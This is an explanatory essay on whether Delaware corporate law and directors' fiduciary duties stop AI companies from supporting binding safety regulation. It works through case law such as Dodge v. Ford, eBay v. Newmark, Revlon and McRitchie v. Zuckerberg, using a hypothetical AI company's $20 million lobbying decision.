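# Does corporate law stop AI companies from supporting binding safety regulation?

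## The claim and the law needed to test it

Most companies that build the most capable AI systems are corporations, and corporate law governs whose interests the people in charge of a corporation must serve. A common view is that they must serve the stockholders, and that an AI company therefore cannot lawfully support a safety law that would cost it money. Binding safety regulation means legally enforceable rules on how companies build, test or release advanced AI, as opposed to promises that a company can withdraw. If corporate law forbids companies to support such rules, legislators should expect resistance even from executives who privately want them. Otherwise, companies that fight the rules do so by choice.

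The weaker form of the claim is that directors may not support a safety law that costs the company money, and the stronger form is that they must oppose it. Proof that companies may lawfully take no position on such a bill would refute only the stronger form, because staying neutral would violate a duty to oppose the bill but not a ban on supporting it.

### Where the claim comes from

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, has put the legal part of the claim most plainly. In May 2023, after he quit Google, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the company was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders". Two years later, in a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that the big AI companies in general are "legally required to try and maximize profits". In another interview,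 which appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, he called this a fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty of a director or officer to act carefully and loyally for the corporation and its stockholders. He added "as I understand it", a fair caution, since he is a computer scientist and not a lawyer. Hinton also uses the point to argue for strong regulation, and he does not take the short further step of arguing that the law bars the companies from supporting it.

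Robert Armstrong's April 2026 Financial Times column, *AI companies are just companies*, is often read the same way, but it attributes the companies' profit-seeking to pressure from investors. Armstrong writes that AI companies will "maximise returns for their shareholders, up to the limits set by law", which treats the law as a limit on profit-seeking. He argues that the investors who have paid for AI demand high returns, that the companies will soon need more of their money, and that a chief executive will lose the job if investors dislike how he or she balances safety and competition. All of this could be true in a country whose law did not require directors to maximize anything.

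Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, reaches a similar verdict in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) by comparing Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have quite different legal structures, yet she observes that all three end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest". She points to the cost of training and running AI systems, which keeps all three raising funds. If companies under different legal rules behave alike, the rules are probably not the main cause of the behavior, so her comparison supports the legal claim less than it might seem to.

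*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (The Nonlinear Library, 2024), a recording of an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, mentions fiduciary duty in passing. Its main thesis, again about incentives, is that investors and suppliers of computing power force leading AI companies to maximize profits, and that the companies then resist outside constraints or bend them to their advantage. The essay also discusses Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI's models. It suggests that if Microsoft had serious reason to think altruistic safety concerns might keep such a model off the market, the spending would be imprudent and might "at worst violate its fiduciary duty". This guarded remark is about investing in a model that its developer might voluntarily withhold. The essay does not say that supporting a restrictive law would also breach fiduciary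 duty.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these scattered remarks make an argument that can be tested:

1. Directors must serve the financial interests of stockholders.
2. Binding safety regulation harms those interests.
3. Directors who have the company support such regulation therefore breach their duty.
4. Courts enforce the breach, and so boards are deterred.

Premise 1 is a statement of law, and its truth depends on which state's law applies and what kind of corporation the company is. Premise 2 is a statement of fact about a particular bill and a particular company, so it could be true for one developer and false for its rival. Premise 3 follows from the first two only if the duty applies to each decision separately, so that directors may not accept a loss on one decision for a gain elsewhere, and only if the duty leaves them little room to judge what counts as a gain.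 Premise 4 is about what happens in court. If it were false, directors might still have a duty to keep the company from supporting the law, but few would worry about breaching it.

Even if all four hold, they establish only the weaker form of the claim. To establish the stronger form, one must also show that directors breach their duty if they don't campaign against the bill when a campaign would save the company more than it costs.

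### A board with $20 million to spend

Northlake is an invented AI company worth $500 billion, a Delaware corporation with no public purpose in its charter. A legislature is considering a bill that would require every developer of advanced AI to get a license, granted after safety tests, before releasing a new model. Northlake's finance staff estimate that the law would cost the company $2 billion a year for ten years in testing, delay and lost sales. The board is considering whether to spend $20 million to help pass the bill.

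These figures are plausible. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in spring 2026 (Evans 2026). Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to the filing that Lévesque cites. A charge of $2 billion a year would therefore hurt a company like Anthropic without bankrupting it.

The $20 million is only one part in 25,000 of Northlake's value. The law would cost the company $20 billion over the decade, or about $12.3 billion in today's money if future costs are discounted at 10 percent a year, which is roughly 2.5 percent of its value. But Northlake's support is responsible for that cost only to the extent that it makes the bill more likely to pass. If the bill would pass anyway, supporting it costs stockholders only the $20 million. If the $20 million raises the chance of passage by five percentage points,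 the expected cost of supporting the bill is 5 percent of $12.3 billion plus the $20 million, or about $635 million.

The same arithmetic shows why the stronger form of the claim is appealing. If Northlake spent the $20 million opposing the bill, the money would pay for itself if it cut the chance of passage by more than about 0.16 of a percentage point. A board that considered only this calculation would fight nearly every costly safety bill it had any hope of influencing. However, the figures leave out anything the law might earn or save for Northlake, and premise 2 depends on what those benefits would be.

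### Corporations, boards and duties

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who own it. It holds property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Stockholders have put money into it, or bought shares from someone who did, and in return they have a claim on its profits and usually a vote. The power to manage the corporation belongs to the board of directors, a small group whom the stockholders ordinarily elect. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business from day to day. An officer can also be a director. Dario Amodei, for example, is Anthropic's chief executive and sits on its board. Stockholders do not normally vote on whether the company backs a bill. At Northlake, the board decides, and the stockholders' main remedies are to elect other directors, sell their shares or sue.

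The board has legal power over officers, but that power is sometimes fragile in practice. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with a state. It sets out the company's purpose and classes of shares, and it can change some of the law's default rules. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) found copies of successive versions of Anthropic's charter that another researcher had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the stated public benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The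 version in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, refers instead to humanity's long-term benefit. The charter also departs from the usual voting rules by having a trust with no financial stake in the company generally elect the majority of the directors.

Directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves or anyone else. If Northlake's directors approved the $20 million in five minutes, with no estimate of what the bill would cost, they would have a problem under the duty of care. If one of them owned a testing firm that stood to win business from the licensing scheme, she would have a problem under the duty of loyalty.

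The claim is about a different case, in which a director has read everything, owns no testing firm, and votes for the spending because she thinks the law will prevent a disaster. Whether she has been disloyal depends on what loyalty to a corporation and its stockholders requires, and on how far a court will second-guess her. Courts start from a presumption in favor of directors who decide honestly and on good information.

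The duty can constrain directors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have gone against their fiduciary duties, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. This is about the strongest example available for premise 1, but it involves a special kind of decision. Delaware courts press directors hardest on price when they sell control of the whole company, and a lobbying budget is a much more ordinary decision.

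### Which state's law applies

The United States has no general federal law of directors' duties. Each state has its own corporate law, and under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its stockholders. This gives a company with stockholders in fifty states one set of rules for its board. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. California can therefore regulate how Anthropic tests a model, but a California court hearing a stockholder's complaint against the directors would generally apply Delaware law.

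A company's legal form matters as much as where it is incorporated. Lévesque describes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh other interests alongside stockholders' financial interests. Evans reported that Musk's AI business, which makes Grok, has been part of SpaceX since early 2026.

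| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Ordinary corporation | Texas, since 2024 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | Delaware |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most directors | Delaware |

Delaware law is the natural place to begin, but it does not govern every company. The forum essay's conjecture about Microsoft would fall under Washington State law. SpaceX was a Delaware corporation until it reincorporated in Texas, which shows that a company unhappy with one state's rules can sometimes move to another state.

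### What counts as support

"Support" covers several acts that differ in expense and in who decides on them. The cheapest is a public statement, which a chief executive can often make without asking the board, though it can still carry risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned prospective investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lobbying means paying staff or outside firms to press the case with legislators and officials, usually from a standing budget.

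Help with drafting is harder to classify, because it can make a bill both more likely to pass and cheaper to obey. A company's engineers and lawyers comment on a bill's text, suggest which models it should cover and point out tests that would not work. If Northlake's lawyers persuaded the sponsors to drop a redundant round of testing and the annual cost fell from $2 billion to $1 billion, a stockholder would have trouble calling that a betrayal, even if the bill then became law. Critics have the opposite worry, that companies will use drafting to write rules that suit themselves.

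The large sums go to campaign spending, whether on candidates, ballot measures or advertising for a bill. Northlake's $20 million is an example. An angry stockholder can point to a definite payment. If the stockholder objected to a speech by the chief executive instead, they would have to show that the speech helped pass the law and that the law then reduced the company's value.

All of these differ from slowing down voluntarily. If Northlake delayed its own models for extra testing, it would bear the cost alone and its rivals could take its customers. Under the licensing law, the rivals would need licenses too. A company can consistently want the rule and refuse to go first, and Anthropic seems to be in roughly that position. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) covered Amodei's appeal in September. In *Anthropic Files Its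 S-1* (October 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for investors to mean that it will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will take the other steps toward a slower pace only if the whole industry does. Armstrong's cautious executives, who lose their jobs, and the forum essay's unreleased model are both cases of a company holding back alone, so they are weak evidence about a board that asks the legislature to hold every company back.

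## What directors owe, and to whom

The first premise, that directors must serve the financial interests of stockholders, is roughly true of an ordinary Delaware corporation, one with no public purpose in its charter. Lawyers call this rule stockholder primacy, and it makes stockholders' long-term financial benefit the directors' ultimate goal. J. Travis Laster is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most disputes about how directors run the state's corporations. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) described the rule as a duty to seek the greatest long-term value for the stockholders of the particular company that the directors serve.

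The rule gives directors considerable discretion. They may raise wages, pay for a hospital or turn away a profitable customer if they expect the company to gain eventually, but they may not substitute a different goal. People who think corporate law requires much more usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, *eBay v. Newmark* and *Revlon*, and in each case the court ordered less than the best-known line in its opinion suggests.

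### Henry Ford and craigslist

In the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. It paid regular dividends of $1.2 million a year. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, decided to suspend special dividends, roughly double the plant, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started making their own cars, sued.

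Ford's own statements hurt his case. He had said his ambition was "to employ still more men, to spread the benefits of this industrial system". In testimony that Kawaguchi reprints, the Dodges' lawyer asked whether he knew of anything in the law about doing people good by making cars, and Ford replied that he didn't know much about law. The trial judge ordered a large dividend and blocked the new plant.

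On appeal in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Ostrander (1919) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He added that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. The court upheld the order to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million, but it let Ford build his plant. Ostrander explained that judges "are not business experts" and that companies must often plan for a distant future. The court also allowed the price cut, although it estimated that the cut would cost at least $48 million in a year.

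So the court ruled against Ford for hoarding cash but let him go ahead with his spending, and Northlake's $20 million looks more like the spending. Roe (2021) gives some reason to think that Ford had a commercial motive, since the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of money for its new River Rouge factory. If so, he had a lawful reason for at least part of his plan but gave the court a worse one. Delaware judges are not bound by this Michigan decision, but they have generally not disagreed with it on this point.

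Delaware's closest equivalent is a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site craigslist. eBay had bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* recounts. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the remaining shares and held two of the three board seats. They let people post most advertisements for free and did not want to change that. After eBay launched a rival site in the United States in 2007, the two men took three steps against eBay. They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. They offered new shares to stockholders who would give craigslist first refusal on their existing ones, which diluted eBay if it declined. They also adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would dilute anyone who built up a large block of shares. In practice, the pill stopped eBay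 from selling its whole stake to a single buyer.

Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler found that they had not proved such a culture existed and that they had acted to punish eBay for competing. He also rejected their defense as a matter of law. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from an outside investor, so they had to promote the company's value for all its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote in his opinion. He canceled the pill and the share issue but allowed the staggered terms.

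A stockholder suing Northlake would certainly quote that line. But Chandler was applying a stricter test that Delaware courts reserve for takeover defenses, where directors may be protecting their own power. Most decisions fall under the business judgment rule, a presumption in directors' favor. Under that rule, he wrote, judges do not question a rational belief that charity, higher pay or a company culture will eventually benefit stockholders. His judgment did not require craigslist to charge for any listing. A lobbying budget does not restrict the sale of anyone's shares or keep a director in office, so the closest parallel would be a Northlake board that openly disclaimed any interest in making money for its stockholders, as craigslist's owners did.

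### The best price, when the company is for sale

In *Revlon*, the Delaware Supreme Court came closer than in any other case to ordering directors to take the highest offer. In 1985 Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the financier Ron Perelman, set out to buy the cosmetics maker Revlon against its board's wishes. As part of its defense, the board exchanged ten million of Revlon's shares for notes, a form of debt that pays interest. Pantry Pride raised its bid repeatedly, reaching $56.25 a share, and announced that it would slightly top any rival offer. But the board agreed to sell to Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, for $57.25 a share. It also gave Forstmann an option to buy valuable parts of the business and other protections that would end the bidding. In return, Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes, which had fallen.

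The court held in 1986 that the directors had been disloyal. Once they decided to sell the company for cash, their job was to get stockholders the best price. But they had cut the auction short, partly to help the noteholders, whose rights were already fixed by contract.

The same opinion explains why the demand does not carry over to lobbying. A company that will stay in business may look after lenders, workers or the public "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". If it treats its lenders well this year, for example, it may borrow more cheaply in five years. Stockholders who are bought out in a cash sale get only the price and none of those later benefits. Northlake's stockholders will still own Northlake after the licensing bill passes or fails, so its board can weigh a cost of $2 billion a year against benefits that arrive later.

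Even directors who face an offer for the entire company, as Twitter's did, have a narrower duty than people tend to assume. A board that has not decided to sell can refuse a high bid. In the 2011 *Airgas* case, which Laster discusses, the Court of Chancery let directors hold off an offer well above the market price because they believed, in good faith and after investigating, that the company was worth more in the long run.

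### Stockholders who own everything else too

James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, accepted that directors must serve stockholders. He argued that prudent investors diversify, so a typical Meta stockholder also owns small pieces of hundreds of other companies. The return on such a portfolio depends much more on the whole economy than on Meta. He concluded that directors who serve stockholders must run Meta in the way best for the economy, and must give up any profit that costs other companies more than Meta gains.

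Economists call harm to outsiders, such as pollution, a negative externality. McRitchie took most of his examples from internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. Meta's own research had found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm had kept people on the site longer but made it, in the words of an internal memo, "an angrier place". He complained that the board boasted of $5 billion in safety spending when the company had spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

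McRitchie's second argument was that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg held Meta shares worth about $67.6 billion, and the company required even its outside directors to own at least $750,000 worth. They gained when Meta beat the market, even if other investors' portfolios lost value. McRitchie therefore wanted the court to drop its usual deference and make the directors prove that their decisions were fair. If that was too much to require of every company, he suggested starting with those big enough to affect the whole economy. Meta's directors did not deny that they ran the company for its own value, but said that the law required them to.

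If McRitchie had won, his rule could have required directors of AI companies to support some safety regulation, the reverse of the usual claim that corporate law stops them from doing so. Suppose that Northlake's licensing law would cost the company $12.3 billion in today's money but spare other listed companies $100 billion in expected damage from AI accidents. An index fund that owns 5 percent of every listed company would lose $615 million on Northlake and gain $5 billion on the rest. Under McRitchie's rule, Northlake's directors would have to count that $5 billion, and they could breach their duty by refusing to support the law.

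Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He conceded that no Delaware court had explicitly said that directors' duties are specific to one firm, but he thought this was because nobody had doubted it. The standard formula is that directors owe duties to the corporation and *its* stockholders. More persuasively, he showed that many settled cases would make no sense under McRitchie's theory. In *Revlon*, the company had accepted only ten million of the 33 million shares that stockholders offered to exchange for notes, so many noteholders probably still owned Revlon stock, yet the directors could not favor them as noteholders. In another case, a company fired a chief executive who owned 15 percent of its shares, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that his claims as an employee were separate from his rights as a stockholder.

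Mergers show most clearly that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. When one public company buys another at a premium, an investor with equal stakes in both gains nothing from the premium, because she both pays and receives it. Yet judges examine the price closely and ignore the other holdings of the seller's stockholders. If directors served diversified investors, judges would ask whether the combined business would do well and would care little about the price. Judges also treat a director's large stake in the company as a healthy incentive, whereas McRitchie saw it as a conflict of interest. Laster traced the same approach back to the early nineteenth century. He reasoned that stockholders entrust capital to a company and that the directors' job is to make it grow.

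Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule would do as much good as promised. Following the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he pointed out that an owner of several competing companies might want them all to produce less and charge more, which would help the portfolio but hurt the public. He took externalities seriously but thought state corporate law was the wrong tool for addressing them. Delaware has about a million people, and companies that dislike its rules can incorporate elsewhere, whereas regulation can reach them wherever they are incorporated. Founders who prefer McRitchie's rule can write it into their company's charter, and Laster drafted sample clauses for them, but Northlake's charter has no such clause.

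Under his decision, Northlake's board has no duty to back the licensing bill for the sake of the wider economy, even if the economy would gain eight times what Northlake loses. If the board does back the bill, it needs a reason connected to Northlake's own value, though that reason can be quite indirect. Laster called it a caricature to say that directors must ignore the harm their company does to others, because a company that becomes a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its stockholders. An AI developer whose customers fear a disaster can plausibly make that kind of argument for regulation.

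### Must directors maximize profit, or may they sacrifice some?

Scholars disagree about what happens when a board cannot, or will not, connect a decision to stockholder welfare. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, takes the strict view. In a 2015 article that Laster quotes, he wrote that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" within the limits of their discretion, and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He meant this as a warning, because he worried that people who imagine that corporate law already protects workers and the environment will neglect the regulation that could protect them.

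Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, applies the same thinking to AI. He argues for strong outside rules because competition for profit pushes even decent companies to behave badly. To stop companies from spending money to weaken those rules, he would require a supermajority of stockholders to approve any plan for political spending. Northlake's board could then not spend the $20 million without that approval, whichever side of the bill it favored.

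The late Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, thought the strict view had very little basis. In a 2008 essay urging her colleagues to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*, she argued that its famous sentence was an aside and that the case concerned a controlling owner's treatment of minority stockholders. She observed that, outside a *Revlon* sale, courts hardly ever penalize a public company's directors for failing to maximize profit. Einer Elhauge of Harvard had gone further in 2005, arguing that directors have the legal discretion to knowingly sacrifice a reasonable amount of profit in the public interest. Courts cannot reliably tell such a sacrifice from a long-term investment, and he thought they should not try very hard, since directors respond to moral and social pressure that scattered stockholders never feel. *Shareholder Wealth Maximization* (Mitchell 2022) similarly argues that, over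 the past century, judges used the rhetoric of profit maximization without imposing positive duties on directors.

The two sides agree about most of what Northlake's board might do. They part over a board that admits it expects stockholders to lose.

| What Northlake's minutes show | Strine | Stout and Elhauge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The directors expect the licensing law to raise Northlake's long-term value | Lawful | Lawful |
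| They want to protect the public and also expect Northlake to gain | Lawful | Lawful |
| They expect stockholders to lose about $635 million and accept the loss for the public's sake | Breach | Within their discretion if the loss is reasonable |
| They are selling Northlake for cash and take a lower bid because the buyer supports the law | Breach | Breach |

An expected loss of $635 million is about an eighth of one percent of Northlake's value, so Elhauge could well call it reasonable. The size would not matter to Strine, because the directors would have chosen the wrong goal.

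Part of the disagreement is about what counts as law. Laster separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. Strine mainly discusses conduct. Stout and Elhauge put more weight on what courts penalize, and they are right that courts penalize very little. But the Delaware decisions since Stout's essay favor Strine. Chandler refused to accept a policy that openly put something else ahead of stockholders' wealth, and Laster wrote that directors may consider other interests only for the company's sake. A careful lawyer would tell Northlake's directors not to rely on Elhauge.

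The directors can easily follow that advice if they honestly believe the law will help Northlake in the long run. Henry Ford and the owners of craigslist got into trouble largely because they were so open about having other aims. Geoffrey Hinton's statement that AI companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits" is therefore defensible for an ordinary Delaware corporation, if "try" means to aim honestly and "profits" means long-term value. Under that reading, a board does not have to oppose every law that would cost the company money.

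### Obeying a safety law once it exists

Once the legislature passes the licensing bill, Northlake's board has much less freedom. Suppose complying costs $2 billion a year, the penalty for releasing an unlicensed model is $100 million, and Northlake releases one model a year. The company would save $1.9 billion a year by ignoring the law and paying the fine. Some economically minded scholars have argued that managers may treat a penalty as a price, and even that they should break a regulation when doing so is profitable.

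Under Delaware law, a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the company gains. Strine, then a trial judge, applied this rule in the 2011 *Massey* case, writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." An explosion the year before had killed 29 miners at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy, which had a long record of safety violations. Massey's stockholders accused the directors of letting management put profit ahead of mine safety law. Strine refused to block the company's sale to a competitor, but he thought the accusation strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Directors may lobby to change a law they dislike, but they must try in good faith to comply in the meantime.

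The duty covers knowing violations, so Northlake could still challenge the licensing law in court, take a reasonable position on an ambiguous clause or stop selling the models that the law covers. It could not decide that compliance was too expensive and knowingly break the law. A stockholder who wanted the board to maximize profit would have no legal ground to demand such a violation.

Directors must also make some effort to find out whether the company is obeying the law. This duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about compliance. He also made liability hard to prove, since a stockholder has to show something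 like a complete failure to set up such a system or, under later cases, a conscious decision to ignore its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder met that standard well enough for the suit to proceed. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and managers had not told the directors about a series of alarming test results. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Strine, held that this did not show the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

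Northlake would be in a similar position under the licensing law. If a model failed its safety tests, the directors would need a way to learn of it before the company released the model. Strine recommends that companies using AI create a board committee for the legal and safety risks of their industry, because audit committees already have enough to do and their members are chosen for financial expertise.

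McRitchie tried to extend the duty of oversight further, complaining that Meta's board had no system for tracking the damage the company did to its stockholders' other investments. Laster dismissed that claim along with the rest, since the directors had no duty to protect those investments. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. In *Citigroup* (2009), Chandler rejected a claim that the bank's directors had breached their oversight duty by missing the dangers of subprime mortgages. If Northlake's engineers warned the board that a model was dangerous, the directors might have to investigate for the company's sake, but *Caremark*, *Massey* and *Marchand* would not oblige them to ask the legislature for a licensing law.

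## How courts review a board's decision, and who can sue

Directors' duty to stockholders requires much more than judges check. This weakens premise 4, that courts enforce the duty and that the threat of a lawsuit deters boards. If someone sues Northlake's directors over the licensing bill, a judge will normally check only whether the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. Even a stockholder with a strong case must find evidence, take control of the lawsuit away from the board and prove a loss.

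### The business judgment rule

In *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware calls the business judgment rule "the centerpiece of Delaware corporation law". Under this rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would serve the company. Unless the person suing overcomes that presumption, the court upholds the decision if it can find any rational business purpose for it, even if it turned out badly.

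That test is very easy to satisfy, as a 1968 case about the Chicago Cubs shows. Philip Wrigley, who held about 80 percent of the team's stock, refused to install lights at Wrigley Field. Every other major-league team played some home games at night, and the Cubs had lost money on baseball for five straight years. William Shlensky, a minority stockholder, sued, alleging that Wrigley cared less about the team's finances than about his belief that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighborhood.

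In *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois appeals court threw out the suit because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges themselves suggested a business reason for Wrigley's decision, that a run-down neighborhood might keep fans away and reduce the value of the ballpark. They did not make Wrigley prove that he had thought of it. The Cubs' parent was a Delaware corporation, and the court relied partly on Delaware cases.

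Wrigley's concern for his neighbors resembles an AI board's concern for the public. If judges will supply a commercial reason for not installing lights at a ballpark, they can surely find one for supporting a law that might prevent a disaster in the company's own industry. But they may be less deferential to directors who have expressly rejected any commercial reason, as a Delaware court was with craigslist's owners four decades later.

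A stockholder can overcome the presumption by proving a conflict of interest, gross negligence or bad faith. If most of the directors have a conflict, they must generally prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. Justice Gary Traynor noted in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) that cases under this strict standard often survive a motion to dismiss. Defendants then face the expense of further litigation and quite possibly a trial.

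Gross negligence means a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The leading example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of Trans Union, had arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation by Van Gorkom. They had no written valuation and had not read the merger agreement. The court held them liable by three votes to two, despite the high premium, and the case later settled for $23.5 million.

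Northlake's directors can avoid this outcome fairly easily. Judges consider how long directors had to decide, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors who rely in good faith on company staff, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, are "fully protected". Spending a few hours reviewing a competent estimate of the bill's effects would normally be enough.

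The main authority on bad faith is the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 decision about the Walt Disney Company. Disney hired the Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, dismissed him after 14 months and paid him about $130 million in severance. Stockholders accused the directors of approving his contract carelessly and then letting him collect the severance. The directors won at trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed. It agreed that the directors had fallen well short of best practice but did not find them grossly negligent.

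The court also held that bad faith requires more than gross negligence. Directors act in bad faith if, for example, they intend to harm the company, deliberately break the law, consciously ignore a duty they know they have, or intentionally act with "a purpose other than that of advancing the best interests of the corporation". A director who gives the company's money to an admirable cause with no thought of the company's interests may therefore be acting in bad faith, even if she isn't greedy.

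A stockholder who cannot prove any of these things can still claim waste, which is an exchange so one-sided that no reasonable business person could think the company got adequate value. A $20 million fee to a consultant who did nothing might qualify. Disney's stockholders also claimed waste, but they lost because the contract obliged the company to pay the severance, and Disney had offered those terms to lure Ovitz from a lucrative business. Northlake's $20 million would buy lobbying and advertising at ordinary prices, so it would not be waste even if the campaign were a mistake.

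### Three boards and the search for records

Suppose that Northlake's nine directors could approve the $20 million in any of three ways.

- **The prepared board** studies the finance staff's estimate, questions outside advisers and records why it expects the law to be worth more to Northlake than it costs.
- **The hurried board** approves the spending in a five-minute call, with no estimate, because the chief executive favors it.
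- **The candid board** reads that the campaign has an expected cost of about $635 million. It records in the minutes that stockholders will lose, and that this does not matter because the law will protect the public.

A hedge fund that owns Northlake shares wants to sue and first looks for evidence. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating wrongdoing. To investigate wrongdoing, the fund needs a credible basis for suspecting it. The Delaware Court of Chancery called this a "low bar" in *Operating Engineers Construction Industry*, but held in *Simeone v. Disney* (2023) that merely disagreeing with a company's politics is not enough.

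In March 2025, Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which limited what stockholders can get from a successful request for company records. They can presumptively see only formal board materials, and the company can impose conditions such as confidentiality, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Just Passed Senate Bill Significantly Amends Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025).

In December 2025, Christian Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, set out the new procedure in *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025). The stockholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. She must describe that purpose and the records she wants with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be specifically related to the purpose. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, she can go to court.

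Even then, a judge will ordinarily order the company to produce only nine kinds of record. These include board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions, but generally not emails or text messages. To get other records, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential.

Robert Moran met even this higher standard. He was the former chief executive of Unation, an events website, and its largest outside stockholder. He had paid $6 a share, and the company later sold stock at $3. He complained that the chairman had withheld information about its finances. Unation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright had to accept Moran's factual claims as true, and awarded him nearly all the records he wanted. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a company with good lawyers would fare.

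The law firm Cooley said in *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) that the compelling-need exception might be read so broadly that it defeats the new rule. Judges have only begun to settle this. In March 2026, *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), on the blog Delaware Litigation, described a magistrate's report that defined the exception after a trial. That same month, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for a Paramount stockholder who wanted to investigate the sale of a controlling stake. The court allowed judges to consider reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged after the stockholder's demand, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The justices split three to two, according to Rosenello and Brown. But the Paramount case began in 2024, so the older and more generous inspection statute governed it.

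These restrictions would do little to protect the candid board, because it put the damaging statement in its minutes. If the hurried board kept no minutes, a judge could order Northlake to hand over their functional equivalent, perhaps an email in which the directors agreed to the spending. SB 21 most helps directors who record a respectable business reason in the minutes but admit in private messages that they do not believe it.

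### Who controls the lawsuit

Northlake bears any loss from the campaign, so the legal claim belongs to Northlake. A stockholder can bring that claim on the company's behalf through a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the hedge fund must first either demand that the directors bring the case or convince a judge that asking them would be futile. If it makes the demand, it effectively concedes that the board is fit to decide whether to sue, and the business judgment rule will usually protect a refusal.

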